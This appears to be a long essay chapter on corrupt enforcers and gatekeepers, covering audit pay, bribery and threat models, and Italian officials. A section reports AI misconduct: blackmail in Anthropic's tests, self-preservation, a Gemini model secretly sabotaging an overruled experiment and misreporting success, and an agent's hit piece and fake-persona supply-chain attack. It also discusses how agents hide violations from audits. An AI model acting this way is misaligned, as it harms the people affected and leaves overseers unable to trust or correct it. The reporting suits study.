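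The bonus doesn't close that gap either, because an auditor who invented every reading would have saved about 26,000 rupees and lost only 17,500 by falling from the top pay band to the bottom. If these averages are roughly right, something else kept auditors honest. They may have feared that the board would drop them from the scheme or take away their certificates, and some may have been willing to do the job properly once somebody paid for it.

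### How much an enforcer must stand to lose

Fear of losing a valuable job is central to the theory that Becker and Stigler put forward in 1974. They proposed that enforcers should have something to forfeit on dismissal: pay above what they could earn elsewhere, a bond deposited on joining, or a pension. Rearranging the minimum-bribe inequality gives the amount at risk, *L*, that is needed to stop a bribe *b* when the chance of discovery is *p*:

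*L* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

To deter a bribe of 10,000, the amount at risk must be 10,000 if the principal detects 50 per cent of corrupt deals. It must be 40,000 if the principal detects 20 per cent, and 190,000 if it detects 5 per cent.

High pay deters corruption less towards the end of a career, since an officer who will retire next month has only one more month of high pay to lose. A pension, by contrast, matters most to people about to draw it. A bond protects the principal from the first day and costs it little, because the enforcer eventually gets the money back. But honest recruits may be unable to raise the sum, and they would have to trust the principal not to invent a reason for keeping it.

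None of these measures works without detection. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

Random checks are most effective against enforcers who cheat routinely. If each report has a one in five chance of a back-check, an auditor who files ten false ones has an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one check. Suppose he takes 10,000 for each false report, and a single failed check exposes all ten and loses him the bribes. He would then refuse the whole 100,000 if he stood to lose only about 12,000 more. False reporting in Gujarat was mostly routine, which may be one reason why a 20 per cent sample had such a large effect.

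A single, very valuable violation is much harder to prevent. Suppose a plant would save 10 million rupees by hiding one chemical spill, and offers nearly all of it to the auditor. If the board detects 20 per cent of such deals, the auditor would need to stand to lose about 40 million to be deterred, and no ordinary auditor has that much. If he has 100,000 to lose, the board would have to detect 99 per cent of deals. The board can also fine the plant heavily, but it can't collect more than the plant owns. Pay alone therefore won't keep an auditor honest once the agent has enough at stake, and an agent that finds bribes too expensive may turn to violence.

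### Penalties and rewards that backfire

Raising the penalty for corruption can do harm even when the stakes are modest. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, study a factory and a corruptible inspector who monitors its pollution, and find that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. The inspector may visit the factory only because she hopes for a bribe. Suppose that she needs to gain at least 500 from a visit to make the effort worthwhile, and that half her visits uncover a violation. When she finds one, she can take a bribe of 2,000, equal to the fine the factory would otherwise pay. If taking the bribe carries an expected penalty of 600, she gains 700 per visit on average, so she visits. If the expected penalty rises to 1,200, she would gain only 400, so she doesn't. The factory then pays neither fines nor bribes, and has less reason to limit its pollution.

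Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribes are an inefficient way to motivate inspectors, and that society should wipe out corruption. But a principal that raises the penalty for bribery must find another way to ensure that inspections happen. In Gujarat, the flat fee covered the cost of sampling, and the back-checks could expose auditors who skipped it.

Rewards for reporting violations encourage effort as well as honesty, but they also tempt enforcers to extort money from innocent people by threatening to frame them. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should not punish this kind of extortion. If extortion no longer pays, an officer who can profitably frame someone will do so, which harms the victim more than paying the officer would. They note that punishment may still help if framing someone takes effort or if some officers are bluffing. They add that officers who earn rewards may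 neglect useful tasks that bring them no personal credit, such as helping with a colleague's investigation.

Becker and Stigler went further than rewards and argued for privatizing much law enforcement. Landes and Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975) that private enforcement is clearly preferable in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed.

Rewards can lead to extortion even when an enforcer can't fabricate evidence alone. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) considers a supervisor who checks whether a worker has made an effort. She may find proof that he did, proof that he didn't, or nothing conclusive. She can hide evidence alone but needs the worker's cooperation to forge it.

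Suppose the employer pays the worker a bonus of 100 when the supervisor produces proof of work. If she has found nothing, the worker can offer her a share of the bonus to help him forge the proof. The employer might prevent this by paying her 100 each time she reports that she found nothing. But when she does find proof that an honest worker did his job, she can now hide it and collect the 100, or make him pay her to hand it in.

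The employer can stop both abuses by paying the worker the same amount and the supervisor no reward, whether or not she finds proof that he worked. That wastes much of what she learns, because a worker who shirked without leaving evidence gets paid too. Khalil and colleagues find that tolerating some bribery costs the employer less. A worker without proof then has to share his bonus with the supervisor and ends up with less than a worker who has it, so he still has a reason to work. They find that the employer should never tolerate extortion, because it takes money from people who did what the employer wanted.

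Polinsky and Shavell don't always agree with Khalil and colleagues. In their example with the $9,600 reward, the best policy stops bribery but allows extortion. The disagreement comes partly from their assumptions. Polinsky and Shavell assume that honest outsiders can detect corruption and, in this example, that officers can rarely frame anybody, whereas Khalil and colleagues assume there are no honest outsiders.

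Which of these policies a principal should choose depends a lot on how easily an innocent party can prove its innocence, because rewards are much more dangerous when proof is difficult. A plant's owner can answer a false pollution reading with a fresh sample, but a driver whom an officer falsely accuses of running a red light often has no evidence to offer.

### Checking the back-checkers

Duflo and colleagues measured the reform for only two years, and they warn that its effects might weaken if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. The engineers from the colleges had to visit each plant to take samples, so its owner could try to bribe them too. If half the engineers took bribes to keep quiet, checking 20 per cent of reports would detect only 10 per cent of the false ones. An auditor would then need to have 90,000 at risk, rather than 40,000, to refuse a bribe of 10,000.

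The board could check the back-checkers in turn with relatively few extra inspections. If each layer inspected a fifth of the work of the one below, 1,000 audits would need 200 back-checks, then 40 checks on those, then eight, and so on, for a total of about 250. The main obstacle is that each layer has an incentive to be honest only because of the layer above it, so the top layer needs some other reason. In the experiment, the colleges sent their readings directly to the researchers, who had no stake in any plant and planned to publish. Most regulators can't count on such supervisors for long.

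Back-checks also work only if evidence of the violation remains. A plant's pollution continues from week to week, so a college could still take a meaningful sample ten days after the audit. Many other violations last only a moment, and the violator may be able to erase the traces.

The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examine this problem in an October 2026 working paper, which Market Business News describes. In their model, an AI agent can take an unauthorised action and then spend effort hiding it. Infrequent random audits deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn beforehand what will be audited, and the developer can build a strong enough penalty into the agent's objective. More frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide theirs. A fall in detected violations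 may therefore mean only that concealment has improved. Gans and Holden did not test these predictions on working AI systems.

Weak evidence, like corrupt back-checkers, raises the amount an enforcer must have at risk to refuse a bribe. If a violation leaves usable evidence one time in four, a 20 per cent audit detects only 5 per cent of violations, and the enforcer must have 190,000 at risk to refuse a bribe of 10,000. Even if the principal audited everything, it would detect only a quarter of violations.

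The best protection is a record that the agent can't alter. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that, by default, an AI agent's own log is the only record of each action. In one of its examples, the agent's log lists three emails, but the log of the gateway that carried them lists four. An auditor with only the agent's log couldn't tell that one was missing.

Where no such record exists, the principal can stage violations of its own. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the principal changes something at random and checks whether the person it is monitoring reports the change. A prison could test its guards this way by sending an employee through the gate with a forbidden tool in her bag. The prison knows the tool is there, so the test doesn't depend on a smuggler leaving evidence. But a corrupt guard may let through only the bags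 he has been paid to ignore and search the rest honestly. To catch him, the prison would also have to offer him a bribe.

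## Higher pay and violent threats in Italian town governments

Criminal groups may turn to violence when officials become harder to bribe. In Italy, these groups make money from public contracts, especially in construction, and mayors and their cabinets decide how to award many of them. The mayors and cabinets are the enforcers here, because they apply the contracting rules to firms that want the work. In *Plata y Plomo* ("silver and lead"), Pulejo and Querubín (2023) compared towns that paid these officials more with similar towns that paid them less. The better-paid officials ran cleaner contracts and suffered more criminal attacks.

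### A pay rise at 5,000 residents

Italian law ties the pay of mayors and cabinet members to their town's population at the latest census. During the study, a mayor earned €1,953 a month in a town of just under 5,000 residents and €2,511 in a town of just over 5,000, which is 28.6 per cent more. Other cabinet members earned about €391 below that threshold and €1,256 above it.

A town of 4,950 people is much like a town of 5,050, and which side of 5,000 each falls on is largely luck. If attacks jump at exactly 5,000 residents, the likely cause is something else that changes there. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. Because few towns are that close to 5,000, Pulejo and Querubín included those within about 1,400 residents of it and gave the nearest ones the most weight. They also fitted a separate trend on each side to avoid mistaking the gradual effect of size for a jump.

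The comparison would be invalid if towns could inflate their census figures to qualify for the higher pay, but towns did not cluster just above 5,000 residents. Pulejo and Querubín also compared thirty other characteristics, including earlier mafia activity. Only the number of foreign residents differed at the threshold, and one difference in thirty is about what chance would produce.

### More attacks on better-paid officials

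Avviso Pubblico, an Italian organisation that campaigns against corruption, collects news reports of attacks on public officials. From these reports, Pulejo and Querubín counted 2,464 criminal attacks from 2014 to 2020, excluding those by angry citizens. Someone sent the deputy mayor of Capaci, in Sicily, a letter telling him he was going to die. In Crosia, in Calabria, someone burned the public works chief's car outside his house. Only about a tenth of the attacks were shootings or physical assaults, and there was one murder.

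In the version published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in February 2026, towns just above the line were 6.3 percentage points more likely to have at least one attack on their mayor or cabinet over the seven years. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just under 1 point to almost 12, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The spread of the data implies that about 5 per cent of the towns below the line had an attack and that the risk roughly doubled above it. When Pulejo and Querubín fitted curved trends instead of straight ones, the estimate stayed the same but became too imprecise to rule out chance.

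Town councillors get no pay rise at 5,000 residents, and attacks on them did not increase there. Attacks by ordinary citizens on the mayor and cabinet did not increase either. Towns just above that size therefore don't seem to have rougher politics in general.

The increase in attacks fell mainly on mayors. Other cabinet members saw no clear increase, even though their pay more than tripled. Pulejo and Querubín attribute this to criminals targeting whoever has the most power over contracts. That is plausible, but attacks still did not rise most among the officials whose pay rose most.

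Some other rules change at 5,000 residents. The most troublesome one requires larger towns to have more experienced auditors, who might provoke criminals regardless of officials' pay. The new auditors started at different times in different towns, so Pulejo and Querubín could look separately at attacks before the auditors arrived. Better-paid officials still seemed to be attacked more, but this test uses less than a third of the attacks and its result is borderline.

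### Cleaner contracts

Since nobody could observe the bribes, Pulejo and Querubín searched more than half a million contracts for practices that help criminal firms. One is pricing a contract just below a legal limit. Below €40,000, for example, a town could choose a firm without competition. In better-paid towns, the surplus of public works contracts priced just under three such limits was 5.1 percentage points smaller, with a standard error of 2.0.

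Towns with higher pay also invited about a fifth more firms to bid when they negotiated contracts for public works. The winning firms were 4.2 percentage points less likely to subcontract part of the work (standard error 1.6). Criminal firms often take their profit through subcontracts. In contracts for goods and services, where these firms are less active, none of the three measures changed clearly.

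Most of the improvement in pricing came at the €40,000 limit. The police check bidders for mafia links on contracts above €150,000, but better-paid towns priced as many public works contracts below that limit as other towns did. Officials who wanted to keep the mafia out would presumably have stopped helping firms avoid the check. The contracts are therefore better evidence of more open competition than of a deliberate stand against organised crime.

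Higher pay might have attracted more honest candidates or changed the behaviour of people already in office. Mayors on the two sides of the line were similar in age, education and profession, although fewer of those above it had right-wing backing. Pulejo and Querubín also followed mayors who were in office in 2011, when the new census reset their pay. Before the census, those about to get the higher pay priced at least as many contracts below the limits as the others. Afterwards they priced fewer, by 5.1 points.

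This is good evidence that sitting mayors changed their behaviour on pricing. The evidence that they improved their invitations to bidders is weaker, and the change in subcontracting was too small to distinguish from chance. Tighter national spending rules applied to the larger towns until 2013 and may explain part of the difference. Higher pay may still affect who takes office below the level of mayor. *Choosing not to lead* (Caria, Cerina and Nieddu, 2023) found that it brought better-educated councillors and cabinet members into Italian local government, but not better-educated mayors.

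Mayors who could not run again behaved much like those who could, so the hope of re-election probably wasn't the main reason for the change. Pulejo and Querubín think better-paid officials had less need for bribes. In proven cases of corrupt contracting, bribes were typically €2,000 to €3,000, while the pay rise gave a mayor almost €6,700 a year before tax.

### How a group chooses between paying and punishing

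The model in *Plata o Plomo?* helps explain why a group that can pay and punish will usually do both. Suppose that yielding costs an official an amount *c*, which covers the risk of prosecution and a bad conscience. The group offers a bribe *b* for yielding and threatens a harm *h* for refusing. The official yields if

*b* + *h* ≥ *c*.

Each unit of harm the official expects therefore reduces the bribe by one unit. But the group spends money on bribes only when officials yield, and on carrying out threats only when they refuse.

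Suppose *c* is 100 and one official in five always refuses. Let the cost of a bribe or an attack rise with the square of its size, since large bribes are hard to hide and serious attacks bring more police. A bribe or attack of size 20 costs the group 20, and one of size 100 costs it 500. With bribes alone, the group pays 500 when an official accepts, which happens four times in five, so it pays 400 on average. With threats alone, it pays 500 only when an official refuses, or 100 on average. The cheapest plan combines a bribe of 20 with a threat of 80 and costs 80 on average. Since the group gets what it wants four times in five, this plan is worthwhile for any favour worth more than 100. Without threats, the favour would have to be worth more than 500.

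The table shows how the group's best plan changes with its costs and the official's.

| Situation | Bribe | Threat | Smallest favour worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 100 | none | 500 |
| Bribes and threats | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Bribes cost the group twice as much | 11 | 89 | 111 |
| Threats cost the group twice as much | 33 | 67 | 167 |
| Both cost the group twice as much | 20 | 80 | 200 |
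| Yielding costs the official 150 | 30 | 120 | 225 |

A crackdown on bribes alone achieves very little here, because the group pays smaller bribes, makes harsher threats, and still pursues almost every favour it did before. A crackdown on threats works better, and a crackdown on both bribes and threats works best.

The last row shows what happens if higher pay gives officials more to lose by yielding. Many groups give up, because the favour they want is no longer worth the effort. The rest threaten more harm and inflict it on the officials who refuse. In this example, however, the share of officials who refuse stays the same, so higher pay makes attacks worse but not more common. Attacks become more common only if more officials refuse, which Pulejo and Querubín think happened in Italy. They suggest that better-paid officials accepted a small risk of attack to keep their jobs free of scandal.

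The model also explains why officials with wide discretion attract more pressure. In the second row of the table, an official who can grant favours worth at most 90 is safe, because no group would gain enough to bother. If the town lets her award contracts worth 150 to the winner, bribing and threatening her becomes worthwhile. Limits on discretion, such as a low ceiling on contracts awarded without competition, can therefore protect officials as well as public money. However, Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge that able people may prefer jobs that give them freedom to use their skills.

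Threats also make the job less attractive, even to people who intend to take bribes. Suppose the salary is 300. An official who refuses the bribe suffers the harm of 80, and one who accepts it gains 20 but bears a cost of 100, so both end up with 220. Nobody who could earn more than that elsewhere will apply. If the group could only offer bribes, it would pay just the 100 needed to cover the official's cost, and the job would still be worth 300.

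Dal Bó and colleagues give an extreme example from Colombia. In 2002 the FARC, a guerrilla army, demanded the resignation of 463 mayors and threatened to kidnap or kill those who stayed. Within two months it had killed two of them, and 222 had resigned. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that a government might have to raise salaries enormously to compensate for such a danger, and that reducing the group's power to threaten may be cheaper.

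### Immunity from prosecution

Some threats work through the courts. A group can bring false charges against an honest official, and a long case can ruin her even if she wins. Legal immunity protects her from this, but it also protects officials who take bribes. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity reduces corruption if the courts are bad and increases it if they are good.

Suppose an official earns 100, would lose 50 in self-respect by taking a bribe, and would lose another 50 if a false charge against her succeeded. If the courts catch her taking a bribe, she loses both her salary and the bribe. The table shows the smallest bribe she would accept.

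| Courts | No immunity | Full immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 10% of corrupt officials and reject 10% of false charges | 17 | 50 |
| Catch 50% of corrupt officials and reject 50% of false charges | 150 | 50 |

With the worse courts, immunity raises the bribe needed to corrupt the official, because it mainly protects her from false charges rather than deserved punishment. The bribe needed is much smaller when the courts are better, because immunity then removes a real danger of punishment. Immunity does not protect her from attacks such as car burning in either case.

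Immunity may also help to fill difficult jobs. During Argentina's economic crisis in 2002, central bank president Mario Blejer asked for legal immunity for the bank's directors, partly because he was struggling to recruit good ones. Congress refused and he resigned.

### Why carrying out one threat makes later bribes cheaper

Officials may doubt that a group will bother to take revenge if they refuse it. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) shows that a group can overcome this doubt if it deals with several officials in turn. The officials don't know whether the group always takes revenge or does so only when it benefits from doing so, but each can see how it treated earlier officials.

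One of their examples has ten officials. Each official loses 3 by yielding and 1.3 if attacked, and the group loses 1 for each attack it carries out. The officials initially think there is a one in ten chance that the group always takes revenge. The first six accept bribes of only 1.7 because they realise that even a group that would rather not take revenge would attack them if they refused, to protect its reputation with the many officials it still has to deal with. The last four can ask for more, from 2.11 up to 2.87, because the group's reputation is less useful to it as fewer officials remain.

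If the eighth official refuses and the group does nothing, the last two know it was bluffing and each demand the full bribe of 3. If the group attacks, they put the chance that it always takes revenge at about one in three, and accept bribes of 2.43 and 2.57. The attack saves the group 1 in bribes, exactly what it cost. An attack on one of the first six officials would have saved more than it cost. If the group could inflict a harm greater than 3, it could make the early officials pay it as well as do what it wanted.

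A corrupt judge can build the same kind of reputation by giving harsh sentences to defendants who don't pay. The legal scholar Ian Ayres argued that Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, who took bribes, had a reason to do this. Richard Posner, a judge in a related appeal, doubted that Maloney had treated such defendants any worse than he otherwise would have. The model supports Ayres on the incentive, but it doesn't show how Maloney actually treated them.

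The timing of the Italian attacks fits the idea of an early warning. Criminals attacked 9.2 per cent of cabinets in their first term and 4.9 per cent of those in their second. But re-elected mayors may include many who had already shown that they would cooperate.

### Pay and protection together

According to the abstract of the journal version, the effects of higher pay subside after three years. This could mean that the attacks eventually worked and officials gave in, or that both sides had less to fight over later in a term. If officials did give in, the town kept paying higher salaries to people who were no longer honest.

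The American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026) concludes that a lasting policy must address officials' safety as well as their incentives. A town that raises its mayor's pay might therefore also guard the mayor's home, investigate every threat and give a distant authority the final say on risky contracts. Pulejo and Querubín tested none of these measures. The case for them comes from the model, in which a criminal group gives up sooner if it can't easily switch between bribes and threats.

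Measures against corruption don't always lead to more violence. *Neutralizing the Tentacles of Organized Crime* examines the effects of the Italian state dissolving town councils under mafia influence between 2010 and 2019. Violence against politicians fell in those towns and stayed lower for two rounds of elections, possibly because criminal groups found local politics too expensive to influence and withdrew, as the weaker groups do in the model when their costs rise.

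The Italian results depend heavily on organised crime. In Calabria, Campania and Sicily, where the mafias began, higher pay raised attacks by 0.71 standard deviations. In the rest of Italy the effect was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero. Even the larger estimate comes from fewer than 200 towns. The study gives little reason to expect that an ordinary builder would attack an inspector because the city had raised her salary. It also cannot show what would happen where criminals routinely kill officials. Few people would refuse a bribe for an extra €558 a month if they expected to be shot, whereas the likely punishment for Italian mayors who refused was a threatening letter or a burnt car.

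## AI agents that put pressure on human gatekeepers

In laboratory tests, AI models have blackmailed a fictional executive with a damaging secret that the tests gave them. In 2026, AI agents put pressure on real people who controlled access to a piece of software. These agents had much less to threaten the gatekeepers with, and the gatekeepers refused.

### The blackmail tests of 2025

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the tests in June 2025. Each model worked as an AI agent at a fictional company and could read the company's email. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes Anthropic's description of an earlier version, in which the emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In the June version, the person having the affair was an executive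 called Kyle. Grok 3 Beta, a model made by xAI, wrote in its reasoning that using the affair as leverage was "risky and unethical" but might be the most effective way to delay its deletion.

Anthropic tested 16 models. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65 to 96 per cent among the leading ones, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 96 per cent. When the researchers removed the threats to the model and its goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

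In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in about 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. A model that recognises a test may therefore look safer than it is. But the comparison is only suggestive, because what a model writes about its situation doesn't always match what drives its behaviour.

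The researchers deliberately left the models few ways to prevent the replacement other than blackmail, and put the secret where the models were bound to find it. They wanted to see whether models would choose harm over failure, and the models always had one harmless option, which was to let the replacement go ahead. Because the scenario was built this way, the percentages don't show how often an AI assistant in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes staged failures of this kind as early warning signs, which developers can measure and correct before they give agents more authority. That description seems fair, as long as nobody treats the percentages as forecasts.

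Kyle would have had good reason to take the threat seriously, because the secret was true and the model could expose it with a single email. Refusing might have ended his marriage, while giving in only meant putting off a software change, so many people in his place would give in. But he might have been able to shut the model down before it sent anything, and if he gave in, the model could use the secret against him again. The tests can't show which he would have chosen, because they measured how readily models make threats and had no real person to respond to them.

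### What newer models do

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Training on similar scenarios in which the model behaved well cut the rate of misconduct across three such tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When Anthropic rewrote the training examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked equally well. This last result is the most encouraging, because examples so unlike the test are less likely to have taught the model merely to recognise it.

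Even so, Anthropic did not trust the test. According to a passage Willison quotes from Haiku 4.5's system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with each model, the company left out the full results because the model often said that it was being tested. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed much less often when it wrote that it was in a test, so a perfect score could reflect better values, a better ability to recognize tests, or both. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

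Anthropic's result also covers only its own models. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang asked four models from different developers to make decisions about shutdown. Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted to preserve itself in 2 per cent of cases when the prompt mentioned no other AI system, and in 83 per cent when the prompt included a peer. The experiment didn't test blackmail, but it suggests that some recent models still have a motive for it.

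Lynch and colleagues tested models from six developers for new kinds of failure. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked at a fictional AI laboratory and objected to an experiment. The project lead, Maya, overruled it and restricted its posting in the team's discussion. In one run, the model reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment, its colleagues would restart it. It secretly altered the files so that the experiment did nothing, reported success, and disclosed this only when Maya asked direct questions. Over 20 runs, it interfered without permission 19 times, 11 of them in secret. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, although most sometimes interfered openly.

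Gemini got past its gatekeeper without threatening her. That may often be the better choice for an agent with wide access to a computer system, because a threat reveals to the gatekeeper what the agent is trying to do. Models can also make threats on somebody else's behalf. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. An agent like this could be dangerous to a gatekeeper without having any aims of its own.

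Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and often adjusted them to particular models, so they warn against ranking models by these results. Newer Claude models no longer blackmail people in the original test, but it's much less clear that AI agents in general have become safe for the people who say no to them.

### An attack on a maintainer

Anyone can propose a change to open-source software, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it and so acts as a gatekeeper for everyone who uses the program. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it.

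matplotlib required a human to be involved in any new contribution, partly to limit the work that falls on its volunteers. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, adds that he had set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself. The agent responded with a 1,100-word attack on its blog and posted a link to it in the matplotlib discussion. According to 404 Media, the post said that Shambaugh had rejected the code because AI agents weren't welcome, and accused him of "gatekeeping".

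The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The operator usually sent the agent only a few words at a time, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" but left it running for another six days. The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about standing down had entered it.

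Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI system. The agent proposed the code, attacked him and apologised within 59 hours of continuous activity, and wrote long posts faster than a person could by hand. This is good evidence that an AI system produced the text, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it. Nobody outside has seen the operator's messages, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part.

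The attack did some harm. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with fake quotations from Shambaugh, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. People who search for his name may now find both the agent's attack and the fake quotations.

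The agent gave no warning before it attacked, so its post was a punishment rather than a threat. The post could still have pushed Shambaugh to change his mind, and Lynch and colleagues describe it as an attempt to coerce him. But accepting the code would not have undone the damage, and his fellow maintainers would have seen him break the project's rule under pressure. They later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

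The post might have had more effect on the next maintainer to receive a proposal from the agent. An AI agent could build a reputation for revenge, as criminal groups do. MJ Rathbun apologised and attacked nobody else, but it left the post up, and other maintainers can now imagine what might happen if they refuse an agent's proposal.

### Invented supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a more elaborate attempt in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge set for seven models. To measure what the models could do at their best, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

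In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent had wrongly concluded this would help it complete the challenge. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to work on, noticed the code and posted a warning. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that two users replied that he was mistaken, and one of them, supposedly an engineer in Germany, pressed the maintainer to accept the change. The agent had invented both users, and The Record adds that it timed their endorsements to look like independent opinions.

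Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He rechecked the code with help from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and was sure after running it in an isolated environment. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. In some runs AISI had supplied the wrong instructions, which made the challenge seem impossible by legitimate means. But agents also broke the rules in some runs with the right instructions, so the error doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI isn't sure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

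The agent offered the maintainer nothing and made no threats, so this was persuasion. It relied on the reasonable assumption that when several people agree, each has looked at the evidence. If one agent controls all the accounts, the second and third opinions add nothing to the first. A maintainer who can't tell which accounts belong to separate people should give little weight to how many of them agree.

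The pressure might have worked if the dispute had been about something harder to check, since AI systems have already moved people's political opinions further than expert human persuaders could. Demir could run the code and see what it did, so he didn't have to decide whom to trust. Most gatekeepers can't test a claim this way. A prison officer who hears that an inmate has reformed, or an official who hears that a rule is unfair, has to rely much more on the person making the case.

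### Why the gatekeepers held out

Both maintainers had little to lose by refusing. A maintainer who rejects a change loses, at worst, a small improvement to the program, and can accept it later if the rejection was a mistake. Accepting malicious code could have harmed the project's users and the maintainer's reputation. Shambaugh suffered greater harm, but only after he had refused.

Neither faced the agent alone, whereas Joyce Mitchell was in effect alone with the inmates at Clinton prison. Other maintainers could read the argument over matplotlib, and Demir, whom the agent had not expected, joined the discussion of the malicious code. Shambaugh could also rely on matplotlib's existing rule that contributions needed human involvement, so he didn't have to win an argument with the agent about the quality of its code.

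These advantages would help less against an agent with money. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers, and a few thousand dollars for a quick approval might tempt some of them. Neither agent tried this. An agent's promise to pay would be more believable if it controlled the funds itself than if it needed its operator's permission.

A better-informed agent would be more dangerous. The post about Shambaugh contained obvious factual errors that he could point out, but he could not have rebutted a true secret. The agent in the 2025 tests found such a secret in the company's email, and many real agents now have permission to read their users' messages. A company can reduce this danger by denying an agent access to the private messages of anyone who can stop it.

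An agent can also try many gatekeepers. If each maintainer independently had a 2 per cent chance of giving way, an agent that approached 100 of them would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one who did. A human blackmailer would risk arrest with each attempt, but a project can do little to an anonymous agent beyond closing its account. GitHub, which hosted the project in the AISI case, suspended the false accounts, but AISI found that agents had passed accounts to one another between runs. Punishing the operator would be a stronger deterrent if anyone could identify them.

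Successful pressure may also be harder to find than failed pressure. AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and an operator without such monitoring might have noticed nothing. If an agent talked a maintainer into accepting a change, the maintainer would consider the approval routine and have no reason to report it. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and it is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

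## Bank time locks, ransom bans and the refusal to give in

A bank cashier held at gunpoint has far more to lose by refusing than a software maintainer does. In the 1860s and 1870s, American robbers exploited this by kidnapping people who knew the combinations of bank vaults. Banks responded with the time lock, which nobody could open before a set hour. The time lock is a simple form of precommitment, because a cashier who can't open the vault can't give in to threats.

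### Why robbers went after cashiers

By the 1870s safes were so good that few burglars could open one before the owner arrived in the morning, according to *A brief history of the time lock industry*. It was quicker to find someone who knew the combination, march him to the bank and threaten him until he opened the vault. The lock inventor James Sargent described the problem in an 1868 patent, which the Hagley Museum quotes. He proposed fitting a safe with two locks set to different combinations, so that two people had to meet to open it.

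The Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts did the opposite. It had hired a safe company, Herring, to fit a new lock to its vault, and Herring's employee William Edson was working with a gang of robbers. According to Mass Moments, a website on the state's history, he took a wax copy of the vault key while pretending to adjust it. He also advised the bank that only the cashier, John Whittelsey, should know the combination, and the New England Historical Society reports that the officials agreed. This meant fewer people could leak the combination, but also that the gang had to force only one man to reveal it.

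According to Moffett's *Stories From the Archives of the Pinkertons*, five masked men entered Whittelsey's house at about midnight on 25 January 1876. They handcuffed the seven people they found there and tortured Whittelsey until he gave them the combination. Sargent's pair of locks would have forced the gang to capture two people, which is harder but possible. With a time lock, even capturing the entire staff would have gained the gang nothing that night.

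A time lock is a clock mounted inside the safe door that blocks the bolts until it has run for the number of hours set at closing time. Before then, even the correct combination won't open the safe. Most models had at least two clock movements, so that the bank could still open its safe if one stopped.

Amos Holbrook had sold a time lock to a bank in Milford, Massachusetts, in 1858, but he made fewer than a dozen. Bankers disliked a lock that kept them out too, and changed their minds only after the kidnappings of the late 1860s, according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. Sargent fitted one of his own to a bank vault in Morrison, Illinois, on 26 May 1874, according to Safeguard Safes' *The origins of the S&G time lock*. His firm, Sargent & Greenleaf, later sold thousands, and its rival Yale entered the market in 1875. Both charged about $400, which could be as much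 as the safe itself cost.

### Heywood's claim at Northfield

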